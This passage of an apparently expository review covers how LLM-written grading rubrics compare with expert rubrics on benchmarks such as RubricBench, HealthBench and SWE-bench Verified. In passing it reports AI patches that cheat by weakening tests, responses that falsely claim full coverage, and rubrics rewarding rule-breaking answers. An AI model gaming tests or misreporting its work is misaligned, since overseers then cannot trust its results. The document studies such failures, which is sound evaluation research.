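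The fine-tuned model's criteria shared slightly more words with the physicians' criteria than those from the version that used retrieval with reasoning (0.311 against 0.304), but its scores agreed less with the physicians' scores (0.457 against 0.495). Its criteria were also further in meaning from the physicians' than those of any other version, including zero-shot.

The training method probably explains this. Fine-tuning rewards the model for predicting the next word of a physician's rubric, and many of those words belong to stock phrases such as "Informs the user that". A model can get better at this by learning how physicians phrase criteria without learning which facts matter for a new question. Criteria with nearly identical wording can also have very different requirements. A response that meets "Advises a dose every six hours" fails "Advises a dose every two hours". Retrieval puts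 physicians' criteria for similar problems in the prompt, so the model can adapt them.

The reinforcement learning result is an even stronger reason not to rely on similarity. The model was rewarded for writing rubrics that resembled the physicians', and it beat zero-shot on both similarity measures, but its score correlation was the lowest of all. Dhole and Agichtein don't identify the cause, but their similarity measures compare only the text of the criteria, so a rubric with the right criteria but the wrong points can rate as similar and still produce the wrong scores.

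### Retrieval helps more in some fields than others

The gains from retrieval on HealthBench don't carry over to every kind of task. *From Cases to Criteria* compared several methods on both HealthBench and *RubricBench*, using a newer generator, Qwen3.7-flash. Its own system, RubricDuo, groups past criteria by the requirement they express. For example, if a user requests a hotel room that costs at most $300 in total for two nights, including fees, the rubric for a similar hotel request might wrongly contribute a limit of $300 *per night*. A restaurant rubric that checks whether the total includes the service charge is more useful, despite the different topic.

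| Method | *RubricBench* recall | *RubricBench* F1 | HealthBench recall | HealthBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 40.0 | 39.1 | 15.4 | 18.8 |
| Retrieval as in RubricRAG | 40.8 | 38.1 | 26.7 | 25.5 |
| RubricDuo | 46.0 | 43.6 | 23.5 | 25.6 |

Ordinary retrieval raised recall from 15% to 27% on HealthBench, but on *RubricBench* it made almost no difference to recall and slightly lowered F1. Medical questions have a lot in common, so the rubric for one often contains something useful for another. *RubricBench* covers everything from coding to chat, so the most similar past question may not be very similar. When the researchers used *RubricBench* rubrics as examples for HealthBench questions, ordinary retrieval again did slightly worse than using the question alone.

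RubricDuo improved both measures on *RubricBench*, where 43.8% of its criteria matched a human one. On HealthBench, its F1 was only 0.1 points higher than that of ordinary retrieval, less than the variation between runs, and its recall was lower.

A newer generator doesn't always have a higher F1 either. Given only the question, Qwen3.5-flash, Qwen3.7-flash and Qwen3.8-flash had recalls of 34%, 40% and 53%. Precision rose from 36% to 41% and then fell to 29%, so the newest model had a lower F1 than its predecessor despite its much higher recall. Yet a judge using the newest model's rubrics agreed with human preferences more often. Another method in the study, CaRG, had a lower F1 than the question-only method but higher preference accuracy. F1 is therefore an unreliable guide to which generator is more useful.

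Generators also differ in the standards they apply. In *Learning to Judge* (2026), Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi had language models design their own evaluation criteria and then apply them. The criteria were clear and relevant to the task, and each model applied its own fairly reliably, but the evaluations diverged between models. GPT-4o agreed with other evaluators more than Llama did. Reliability fell on tasks that depend on factual knowledge, where developers would most like to replace expensive experts.

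The evidence suggests that we can infer little about one generator's recall from another's. Chen and colleagues go further and conclude that it is a mistake to generate a rubric once and apply it to all models. The evidence doesn't establish that, since a shared rubric at least holds every model to the same standard.

### A much higher figure from software documentation

The most favourable result comes from *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which AI agents update the documentation of open source software. Across 21 tasks, the generated rubrics had an average recall of 0.892 against criteria from the projects' maintainers, with more weight on the most important criteria. In an overlapping set of 23 tasks, they covered 220 of 242 maintainer criteria (90.9%), missed 17 and conflicted with five.

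The generator had far more information than a prompt. A research agent read the code, searched the internet, and could install the software and test it. A model then turned the findings into criteria and revised them after comparing several candidate documentation updates. Finally, a second model, from a different family, challenged any criterion that lacked evidence, and the two models debated it. In one debate, about whether the documentation had to explain how a command handles web addresses, both models agreed that the behaviour was real, but the first made the criterion low priority in response to the second's arguments.

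Some of the difference from *RubricBench* probably comes from how the comparison was set up. The maintainers commented on candidate updates, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned their comments into draft criteria for them to edit and approve. They never saw the generated rubrics, but a model had shaped the wording of the reference criteria. Both the maintainers and the generator had also looked at candidate updates, which could have drawn their attention to similar issues. The sample is also small, with one maintainer for each task. The result shows that high recall is possible when a generator can investigate the task, but not how much of the gain came from the investigation.

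Liu and colleagues also found that the two kinds of rubric gave similar scores to the same updates. The scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.755, and the two rubrics ranked pairs of updates for the same task in the same order 85% of the time.

### When an unmatched criterion is sound

In *DOGBENCH*, the generators wrote 361 criteria for the 23 tasks. The maintainers' rubrics covered 216 of these at least in part, conflicted with eight, and had no counterpart for the other 137.

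Of those 137, 76 were routine checks that reviewers often leave unstated, such as following the project's formatting conventions or not inventing commands. Writing these checks down can be useful because an automated judge that follows a rubric literally might accept an update with a made-up command, which a maintainer would reject even if the rubric didn't mention it. When experts later looked at the generated rubrics, they often agreed with criteria they hadn't thought of themselves, although this follow-up was small and informal.

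In the walking tour example, "gives opening hours for each attraction" and "uses a heading for each stop" both count as unmatched. The opening hours are probably worth checking, because elderly visitors could otherwise walk a long way to a closed museum. Someone has to judge each unmatched criterion on its merits to tell the useful ones from the spurious ones. The unmatched rate is an upper limit on the share of spurious criteria only if every matched criterion is sound, and some may not be, because expert rubrics contain mistakes too. In the labour example, the physicians' rubric gives 7 points for saying that "light pressure" may help a prolonged labour and deducts 10 for advising "light abdominal pressure" to stimulate contractions. A generated criterion could match one of these and contradict the other.

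A useful baseline would be how closely two experts' rubrics match each other. If two physicians writing separately covered only 60% of each other's criteria, a generator with 50% recall would be doing well. The *RubricBench* annotators produced two independent versions of each rubric, so this comparison was possible, but the published agreement figures cover only the matcher.

### What counts as a match?

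The definition of a match can change the result more than the choice of generator. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, tested this on 105 HealthBench questions. They generated rubrics with Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Opus 5, then gave a matcher three different definitions:

- Two criteria match if they measure the same thing, so that knowing whether a response meets one is a strong clue about the other.
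- They match if changing a response to meet the generated criterion would also make it meet the expert one.
- They match if the generated criterion logically entails the expert one, meaning that every response that meets the first must also meet the second.

For the same rubrics, F1 ranged from about 0.5 to about 0.1 depending on the instructions given to the matcher. The entailment rule produced the lowest values.

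The walking tour shows how this can happen. "Schedules rest breaks" entails the expert's criterion on rest breaks. "Points out benches and cafés" doesn't, because a guide could point them out and keep walking. "Avoids stairs" doesn't entail that the route suits people with limited mobility, because it could go up a steep cobbled hill. Only one match is left, so recall falls to 1/5, precision to 1/8, and F1 from 0.39 to about 0.15.

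The strict rule is better for deciding whether a generated criterion can replace an expert one, while the loose rule is better for checking whether the generated rubric covers the same issues. Figures produced under different rules aren't comparable, so the difference between the 0.892 from *DOGBENCH* and the 26% to 54% from *RubricBench* doesn't measure the gap between the two sets of rubrics.

Graded similarity doesn't avoid the problem if researchers then choose a threshold. Skalnes and colleagues report each generated criterion's similarity to its nearest expert criterion on RubricRAG's 0 to 9 scale. The table shows the results for Opus 5, split by whether a response from GPT-5.6 Terra passed or failed each criterion.

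| Minimum similarity for a match | Share of passed criteria that match | Share of failed criteria that match |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69% | 59% |
| 5 | 41% | 30% |
| 7 | 22% | 13% |
| 9 | 3% | 2% |

*Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares rubrics for PaperBench, a benchmark in which AI agents try to reproduce the experiments in research papers. It converts the rubrics into checklists and matches their criteria with an embedding model instead of a language model. The embedding model represents each criterion as a list of numbers, and two criteria match if their cosine similarity (a measure of how closely the lists align) is above 0.7. This method is consistent and takes little compute, but the threshold doesn't directly measure whether two criteria would accept the same responses. "Uses a learning rate of 0.01" and "uses a learning rate of 0.001" would probably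 have a high similarity, even though they require different settings.

Score correlation avoids the need to define a match, but it depends on which responses the researchers grade. Dhole and Agichtein used one response to each of many questions, so their correlation shows whether two rubrics agree on which questions got good answers. A developer choosing between chatbots needs to know whether the rubrics agree on which of several answers to the same question is best. For that, researchers can calculate a separate correlation for each question and average the results. Hong and colleagues do something similar with about five code repositories for each research paper. With so few repositories, each disagreement has a large effect on the correlation. Swapping two neighbours in otherwise identical rankings of five lowers Spearman's correlation from 1.0 to 0.9.

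The correlations changed when Skalnes and colleagues varied which models' responses they graded, but the ranking of the three generators stayed fairly stable. Score correlation may therefore be more useful for comparing generators than for deciding whether any of them is good enough.

The similarity ratings suggest that generated rubrics resembled expert ones more on things GPT-5.6 Terra already did well than on things it still needed to improve. Generated criteria that the model's responses passed had an average similarity of about 4.5 to the nearest expert criterion, compared with about 3.5 for criteria the responses failed.

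## Do generated criteria lead to the right verdicts?

The number of criteria a generated rubric shares with an expert's doesn't determine whether a judge using it will pick the better response. Researchers can test this directly by measuring preference accuracy, which is how often the judge picks the response that people preferred. To see how much the rubric matters, they keep the judge, the prompt and the responses fixed, and change only who wrote the rubric.

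### Changing only the rubric

*RubricBench* makes this comparison on its 1,147 pairs. The judge model marks each response as meeting or failing each item on a checklist, then picks a winner. Either the judge model writes the checklist from the request alone, or the human annotators write it. As a baseline, the same model picks a winner with no checklist. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

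| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Gain from own rubric | Human rubric | Further gain from human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 19.0 | 84.9% | 27.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 6.5 | 73.4% | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 3.1 | 82.9% | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 4.4 | 84.7% | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 1.6 | 85.3% | 27.3 |
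| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 2.4 | 84.2% | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 3.1 | 82.5% | 22.1 |

DeepSeek gained 19 points from its own rubrics, but the other judges gained 2 to 7. Human rubrics added another 22 to 28 points for every judge. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest judge, did better with human rubrics than any other judge did with its own.

Extra computation didn't close the gap. When the number of sampled rubrics per request rose from 4 to 32, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash's stayed at about 57%. Extra rounds of refinement changed accuracy by a point or less. Adding human criteria helped steadily. With two randomly chosen human criteria per request, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4%, compared with about 57% with 32 generated rubrics. With up to eight human criteria, it reached 85.3%.

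### How a generated rubric reverses a verdict

One case in *RubricBench* is the impossible coding request described earlier. The user wanted generic Java code that converts SQL database queries into queries for MongoDB, a different kind of database, and asked for it "to handle all the cases". The table compares the two rubrics and their verdicts.

| | Human rubric | Generated rubric |
|---|---|---|
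| "All the cases" | The response must admit this is unrealistic | The response must deliver it |
| Scope | It must state which queries it supports and which it excludes | Not checked |
| Code | It must work for the stated subset | It must use particular libraries and a particular design, neither of which the user requested |
| Response A, a partial converter that claims to handle everything | Rejected | Accepted |
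| Response B, which admits the limits and proposes covering a subset | Accepted | Rejected |

The generated rubric has no criterion that penalises Response A's false claim, so adding twenty more criteria about Java could still leave the verdict on this pair wrong. This may be why sampling more rubrics doesn't help. If every rubric is written by taking the request at face value, they will all lack that criterion.

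The safety pairs show the same reversal on a larger scale. Gemini 3 Flash was right on 25.3% of them with its own rubrics and 91.3% with human ones. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so the model's own rubrics usually favoured the response that people had rejected. In many of these pairs people preferred a refusal, and a checklist built from the request gives points for complying. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) also finds that generated rubrics can reward rule-breaking answers over honest ones. The measured rate ranged from 33.3% to 75.6% for the same attacks and scores, depending on how the researchers verified violations.

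### Why human rubrics stop near 85%

Even with human rubrics, the best judges get about 15% of the pairs wrong. The judges themselves cause some of these errors. One user needed a complete replacement for a function that spaces out planets in a game, and the human rubric required a ready-to-use snippet. The judge noted that one response had no such snippet but chose it anyway because it diagnosed the problem better. *RubricBench* also lists the SQL request as a judge error. There, the judge had the human rubric but chose a response because it compiled, even though the conversion logic consisted only of comments.

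Another case on the list looks more like a fault in the human rubric, which was missing a criterion. Two responses with advice about hydration both met every criterion it had, so the judge made up its own tie-breaker.

Aich and colleagues object that judging a rubric by how well a model performs with it mixes up the rubric with the model. *RubricBench* has a partial answer, because two people also graded a random sample of 100 pairs:

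| Grader | Human rubric | Gemini's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

People's accuracy fell by 31 points when they had to follow the generated rubrics, so the gap isn't mainly due to models misapplying good criteria. The 9-point difference between people and Gemini on the human rubrics is a very rough estimate of Gemini's own errors as a judge, because with only 100 pairs the margin of error on that difference is also about 9 points.

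### Unusual pairs and shared standards

*RubricBench* concludes that the main obstacle is writing the rubric rather than applying it. The evidence for this is strong on these pairs, but many of them are designed to be deceptive, so a judge that goes by length, formatting or confidence can do worse than chance. On three broader preference benchmarks, *Support Vector Rubrics* reports that GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% without a rubric, so a rubric could add at most 13 points there, not 25.

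The baselines also depend on details of the set-up. GPT-4o-mini with no rubric scored 40.2% in *RubricBench* and 56.1% in *Support Vector Rubrics*, on the same pairs with almost the same prompt, and it isn't clear which figure is right. DeepSeek's 19-point gain may be due as much to a low baseline as to its rubrics.

Later tests make the benefit of self-written rubrics look even smaller. *Support Vector Rubrics* ran five judges on the *RubricBench* pairs in 2026:

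| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.2% | 59.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.1% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 63.7% | 57.6% |
| Average | 57.4% | 57.3% |

GPT-5.4, tested separately, got 61.1% with no rubric and 60.3% with its own. In October 2026, *Rubricon* compared six more elaborate ways of generating rubrics, which scored between 52.4% and 59.8%. Those figures are no higher than the others, though they aren't directly comparable because they count only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.10. None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026, which might write better criteria.

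The human rubrics may do well partly because their writers share the labellers' standards, such as following instructions exactly. The writers didn't fit the rubrics to the preference labels, since they never saw the responses and the labels came from older datasets. But the curators selected pairs in which people had preferred substance to polish, so the labels probably reflect that standard more than ordinary preferences do.

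*Support Vector Rubrics* provides some indirect evidence. Its method learned a bank of 1,024 reusable criteria and their weights from about 36,600 labelled pairs in HelpSteer3, one of the datasets *RubricBench* draws on. The researchers removed training examples whose text overlapped with the benchmark, but the remaining examples still reflect the labellers' tastes. GPT-OSS-120B reached 82.8% accuracy using six criteria from the bank for each request, against 83.1% with the human rubrics. A judge can therefore do about as well with criteria learned from what this kind of labeller tends to prefer as with human rubrics. Much of the gain came from the learned weights, since accuracy fell to 64.3% when the selected criteria counted equally.

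The learned and human rubrics had nearly the same accuracy, but they got different pairs right. On 26.8% of the pairs, one was right and the other wrong. If their errors were completely unrelated, we would expect about 28%:

$$0.828 \times 0.169 + 0.172 \times 0.831 \approx 0.28$$

In one of these pairs, a user wanted help polishing a personal statement for graduate school. The learned criteria favoured a neat list of suggestions, while the human rubric correctly favoured the response with the revised statement. In another pair, a user wanted a short, polite email, and the human rubric wrongly rewarded a longer one that raised topics the user hadn't mentioned. Preference accuracy can't show which of two rubrics has the right criteria when both predict people's choices equally well.

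### Is a weak rubric worse than none?

Generated rubrics can make a judge less accurate. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, had GPT-4o write rubrics from the prompt alone and then judge with them. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, accuracy fell from 55.6% with no rubric to 42.9%. On PPE, a large collection of votes by chatbot users, it fell from 67.1% to 55.2%. Accuracy fell by similar amounts with Llama 3.1 405B.

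An accuracy of 42.9% is worse than guessing, possibly because of ties. In this method, a response wins only if its total score is strictly higher, and two competent answers will often both meet broad criteria such as "explains the reasoning clearly". If the researchers counted the resulting ties as errors, vague criteria alone could reduce accuracy to below 50%.

Showing the generator eight sample responses helped. GPT-4o then scored 66.8% on JudgeBench, well above its score with no rubric, but its 64.7% on PPE was still slightly below its no-rubric score. Llama scored slightly lower on both benchmarks even with these rubrics than with none.

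*C2* separates good rubrics from bad ones. Two small judge models compared pairs of responses in which the rejected response was more polished than the preferred one. For each pair, the judge's base model wrote five rubrics, and GPT-5 rated each one from 1 to 5. The table covers the 300 pairs that had at least one rubric rated 4 or 5 and at least one rated 1 or 2.

| Judge | No rubric | Random rubric | Highly rated rubric | Poorly rated rubric |
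|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0% | 62.4% | 74.7% | 49.3% |
| Tulu3-8B | 50.3% | 48.3% | 58.5% | 39.6% |

Random rubrics made little difference on average, but the average combines large effects in both directions. The judges followed the rubrics, including the bad ones. However, GPT-5's ratings of the rubrics weren't independent of the outcome. It rated each rubric partly on how well it separated the preferred response from the rejected one, so a high rating already implied that the rubric favored the preferred response. The experiment therefore shows that a bad rubric can mislead a judge, but not that anyone could identify the bad ones without knowing which response was preferred.

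Self-written rubrics seem to do the most harm where the judge was already doing well. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, they reduced GPT-OSS-120B's average accuracy on the three general benchmarks from 87.0% to 78.5%. Accuracy fell from 96.1% to 80.7% on ordinary chat but rose slightly, from 67.5% to 70.2%, on precise instruction following.

*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split when Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged with rubrics from GPT-4.1 mini. The judge's average score over ten test sets rose from 64.9% to 71.3%, with the largest gain on precise instruction following, but its score on ordinary chat fell from 89.6% to 79.6%. This makes sense because a checklist helps a judge keep track of explicit requirements, such as a word limit, but for a casual question it can replace a sound overall impression with a few arbitrary points.

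### Deriving criteria from preferences

If criteria written from the prompt alone are unreliable, an alternative is to infer them from people's choices. For *OpenRubrics*, Liu and colleagues showed a model a request with its preferred and rejected responses, and asked for two kinds of criteria: "hard rules", which the request states, and "principles", which are more general qualities such as sound reasoning. The same model then judged the same responses using its rubric, and the researchers kept the rubric only if the model chose the response labelled as preferred.

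This is the same kind of filter as *CDRRM* uses, and it has the same weakness. The rubrics are selected for agreeing with the labels, so that agreement doesn't show that they are right.

Many of the labels came from two reward models (models trained to predict human preferences) rather than from people. These models ranked the responses to the science and medical questions. A rubric that explains those rankings may only describe what a reward model tends to score highly.

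Liu and colleagues used the rubrics that passed the filter to train an 8-billion-parameter generator and a judge of the same size. Together they averaged 70.1% on the ten test sets, compared with 57.7% for the untrained model writing and applying its own rubrics. The test pairs were new, so these scores are better evidence than the filter results. But training changed both the generator and the judge, so the gain can't all be attributed to the criteria.

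Auto-Rubric, from Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, needs far less data and produces one set of criteria for every request:

1. A model proposes criteria that might explain why people preferred one response in a pair.
2. A judge applies them to the pair. If it picks the wrong response, the model revises the criteria and tries again, up to a limit.
3. The method compares the surviving criteria with an embedding model and keeps a small set whose meanings differ as much as possible.
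4. It repeats this with new pairs until the set stops changing, then groups the criteria under a few broad headings.

Auto-Rubric settled on about 60 criteria, grouped under five headings, after 70 pairs. These criteria raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 6.5 points to 80.9% on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, compared with 78.2% for a reward model of the same size trained on 26 million pairs. The version of Auto-Rubric that *RubricBench* tested reached only 56.8% on that benchmark's harder pairs.

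### Testing one criterion at a time

A rubric's overall accuracy doesn't reveal which criteria are doing the work. Xie and colleagues therefore define three measures for a single criterion, all calculated on held-out pairs:

- Coverage is the share of pairs in which the criterion favours one response over the other, rather than treating them as tied.
- Precision is the share of those pairs in which it favours the response people preferred.
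- Contribution is the accuracy the whole rubric loses when the criterion is removed.

For a rubric $R$ and a criterion $j$, the last of these is

$$\text{contribution}_j = \text{accuracy}(R) - \text{accuracy}(R \text{ without } j)$$

Suppose a rubric for medical advice is right on 150 of 200 held-out pairs, or 75%. The figures below are invented.

| Criterion | Favours one response | Right when it does | Coverage | Precision | Contribution |
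|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 120 pairs | 90 | 60% | 75% | 6 points |
| Stays on topic | 100 pairs | 75 | 50% | 75% | 0 points |
| Warns about a dangerous drug combination | 2 pairs | 2 | 1% | 100% | 1 point |
| Uses headings | 100 pairs | 60 | 50% | 60% | 1.5 points |

"Stays on topic" has a contribution of zero because it overlaps with "answers the question". If two criteria are near-duplicates, each can have a contribution of zero even though the rubric needs one of them. Developers should therefore remove criteria one at a time and recalculate the contributions after each removal.

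The drug warning also contributes little, because it matters in only two pairs. Deleting it would still be a serious mistake. A criterion about a rare error can't add much to average accuracy, even when the error is dangerous.

"Uses headings" has the opposite problem, because it contributes more than the drug warning but has nothing to do with whether the advice is sound. If the labellers tend to like headings, the criterion will predict their choices on new pairs too. Testing on held-out pairs protects against criteria that fit accidents of the training data, but not against a bias that the labellers bring to every pair.

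This happened with *Support Vector Rubrics*, where 118 of the 159 criteria for code in the learned bank concern formatting, such as whether the code is in a properly marked block. HelpSteer3's preferences on code often depended on presentation, so the method learned to check it. The researchers report that nicely formatted but broken code could outscore a plainer solution that worked.

Length is harder to spot, because a criterion such as "explains the answer thoroughly" doesn't mention it. One check is to split the held-out pairs by whether people preferred the longer response. If the criterion's precision is 80% when they did and 35% when they preferred the shorter one, it is probably measuring length. The *RubricBench* pairs are useful for this because many of the rejected responses are longer.

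### How many pairs are enough?

Small samples can make a useless criterion look good. If a criterion agrees with people on 60% of 200 pairs, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{200}} \approx 0.068$$

or about 7 percentage points either way. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 67%. And this assumes the criterion favours a response in all 200 pairs. "Uses headings" does so in only 100, which widens the margin to almost 10 points. Its precision could be barely above chance.

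Testing many criteria makes this worse. Suppose a generator writes 20 criteria that have no relation to quality, and a developer keeps any that beat chance at the 5% significance level. On average, one will pass, and there is a 64% chance that at least one does. In a bank of 1,024 useless criteria, about 51 would pass. The developer can set a stricter threshold (0.25% for each of 20 criteria) or retest the survivors on new pairs.

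*Rubricon*'s best method beat the runner-up by 0.5 points on the *RubricBench* pairs. Each score has a standard error of 1.9 points, so this lead means very little. The 22-to-28-point gaps between generated and human rubrics are much too large to be sampling noise.

### Checking rubrics against software tests

Preferences always reflect the labellers' tastes. For software, researchers can use a more objective standard by checking whether the code passes its tests. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) uses this standard on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open source projects.

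For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored the project's code and wrote a rubric. The criteria covered whether a patch (a proposed code change) edits the right places, meets the request, avoids cheating such as weakening the tests, and looks likely to run correctly. A coding model then wrote 16 patches, and GPT-5 graded them against the rubric without running any code. The researchers checked whether the highest-scoring patch passed hidden tests that neither the rubric writer nor the grader had seen.

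| How the patch is chosen | Patches by Qwen3-32B | Patches by Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5 judges directly, with no rubric | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Tests written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Rubric written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Best possible choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The generated rubrics beat direct judging by about 4 points with both coding models, on a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's taste. The gain is modest, and with 500 problems some of it could be chance.

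Access to the code seems to have mattered. When Claude wrote rubrics from the problem description alone, results fell 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B's patches, to slightly below direct judging, and 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder's. One of these rubrics included the criterion that a patch "targets code paths handling relational operators", while the version written with access to the code specified the exact class and method to change.

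The choice of rubric writer also mattered more than the choice of judge. On Qwen3-Coder's patches, replacing the strongest version of the judge (GPT-5 with high reasoning effort) with the much weaker GPT-5 mini reduced the result from 55.0% to 52.6%. Replacing Claude as the rubric writer with Qwen3-32B reduced it from 54% to about 43%. Qwen3-32B failed to produce a usable rubric for about a quarter of the problems, which is equivalent to choosing at random on them and would account for roughly 4 points of the drop. The rest probably comes from worse criteria. This result uses a different standard from *RubricBench* but supports its conclusion that the main difficulty is in writing the rubric.

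Across all the patches by Qwen3-32B, a randomly chosen patch that passed the tests had about an 89% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen one that failed (an AUROC of 0.886). This figure somewhat overstates how well the rubrics work, because it compares patches for different problems. Passing patches come mostly from easy problems, where most patches may score well anyway. The results for choosing among 16 patches for the same problem better show how useful the rubrics are.

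Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-5 grade 100 criteria written by Claude and 100 written by Qwen3-32B five times each, to measure how often its verdicts changed. At least one verdict differed for 2% of Claude's criteria and 9% of Qwen3-32B's. Specific criteria are probably easier to grade consistently, but with 100 criteria from each generator, the difference could be due to chance.

Tests are not a perfect standard either, since a patch can pass them and still be a poor fix. The researchers had GPT-5 classify the rubric criteria failed by patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. It labeled 54% of these failures useful, most often because the patch missed the root cause or an unusual case that the tests didn't cover. It labeled the other 46% unhelpful, for reasons such as the criterion requiring one particular fix. GPT-5 had also graded the patches, so it was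 partly reviewing its own verdicts.

Scoring patches that developers wrote and the projects accepted is a stricter check, because a good rubric should give them nearly full marks. These patches averaged 0.82 under Claude's rubrics and 0.67 under Qwen3-32B's. Criteria about where to make the edits were a recurring cause of lost points. Some required a particular location, so a correct fix elsewhere was marked down.

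## How can missing criteria be detected?

A missing criterion is hard to notice because nothing in the rubric shows that it is missing. A reviewer who approves criteria one at a time can pass a rubric that omits the most important one. Scores are not much help either. They can expose a spurious criterion when a good response scores low, but a missing criterion lets a bad response score high, which reveals the problem only to someone who knows the response is bad.

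Suppose a parent asks about a child's ear infection, and the rubric checks whether the response recommends pain relief, explains when antibiotics help, and lists the signs that the child should see a doctor. These criteria are sound, but a response that suggests "pain/fever medicine (like aspirin)" can still get full marks, even though aspirin can give children Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness.

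The rubric is invented, but the aspirin advice is a real test case from *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026). The original response suggested acetaminophen or ibuprofen, and a model replaced them with aspirin as a test of whether grading with a rubric would detect the change.

### Planting an error on purpose

Researchers can detect missing criteria through error injection. They take a response, add one known fault without looking at the rubric, and grade both versions with the same rubric and judge. If the score doesn't fall, either the rubric has no criterion that covers the fault or the judge failed to apply one. Comparing the rubric with one written by an expert can also reveal missing criteria, but only those the expert thought to include.

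The person or model adding the fault shouldn't see the rubric, because they could easily pick a fault that it already mentions. The test would then show that the existing criteria work but do little to detect missing ones. *Rubricon* instead uses the rubric to look for faults that the criteria miss, by asking a model for the weakest plausible response that still meets every criterion.

Each pair of responses has three possible outcomes. The original scores higher (a win), the two scores are equal (a tie), or the faulty version scores higher (a loss). Paired AUROC combines them into one number by counting each tie as half a win:

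$$\text{paired AUROC} = \frac{\text{wins} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

The measure counts each tie as half a win, so 40% wins, 40% ties and 20% losses give 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60. A value of 1 means the original response always scores higher, and 0.5 is chance. Each comparison uses two responses to the same question, so easy questions can't inflate the result as they could in the pooled AUROC for software patches.

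The single number can hide important differences between rubrics, so the shares of wins, ties and losses are worth checking too. A rubric with 20% wins, 80% ties and no losses also gets 0.60. It misses most errors but never rewards one, while the rubric with 20% losses changes its score more often, sometimes in the wrong direction.

### Thirteen kinds of medical error

Farrow and colleagues drew up a list of 13 error types from published studies of medical chatbots and revised it with a panel of clinicians. They then planted these errors in responses to questions from three benchmarks:

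1. OpenAI's o3 model answered each question.
2. Two other models decided which error types could plausibly fit the answer. A dosage error, for example, needs an answer that mentions a dose. Both models had to agree.
3. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite added one error and left the rest of the answer alone.
4. A program checked the size of the edit. For a dosage error, the model could delete at most six tokens (words or parts of words) and add at most six.
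5. A judge model checked that the intended error was there, that it could affect diagnosis or treatment, and that the answer still read naturally. An edit that failed either check got one more attempt.

Twelve reviewers then looked at 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers per pair. Five were doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and one a pharmacist. They saw the changed passage highlighted and decided whether it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. They said it could in 80.3% of the 234 reviews.

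The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of the pairs. Most disagreements involved four types of error that add to or exaggerate an answer without directly contradicting it, such as an invented study. One edited answer about hair transplants cited a made-up registry analysis to support a figure that was already correct. A physiotherapist thought this wouldn't change the patient's care, while a doctor thought it might make the patient more likely to consent. For dosage errors, threshold errors and advice to wait when a patient needs care, the reviewers always said the error could change care.

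### Most planted errors left the score unchanged

Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench and for HealthBench Professional, a newer set of 525 tasks that clinicians might give a chatbot. *LiveMedBench* (2026) takes its cases from online medical discussions and uses model-generated rubrics.

| Benchmark | Rubrics | Wins | Ties | Losses | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Expert | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
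| *LiveMedBench* | Generated | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | Expert | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

Ties were the most common outcome on all three. The clinicians' reviews suggest that a fifth of the errors were too minor to matter, which would make some ties reasonable, but not this many.

The table doesn't show whether experts or models write better rubrics, because the benchmarks use different questions. HealthBench Professional probably comes last because its rubrics are short, averaging about two criteria per question, compared with more than 11 in the HealthBench sample.

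The results vary widely by type of error. The last column below gives the share of cases in which HealthBench had no question-specific criterion about the content the error changed, according to a majority vote of three models.

| Error type | Effect of the edit | HealthBench AUROC | *LiveMedBench* AUROC | No relevant criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | Tells someone who needs care to wait | 0.846 | 0.680 | 24% |
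| Treatment error | Recommends treatment that contradicts the evidence | 0.774 | 0.665 | 45% |
| Missed contraindication | Recommends a drug that is unsafe for this patient | 0.761 | 0.580 | 47% |
| Over-triage | Sends someone with a minor problem to emergency care | 0.675 | 0.577 | 47% |
| Omission | Removes an important step or safeguard | 0.615 | 0.551 | 35% |
| Wrong diagnosis | Replaces the likely diagnosis with a wrong one | 0.593 | 0.591 | 41% |
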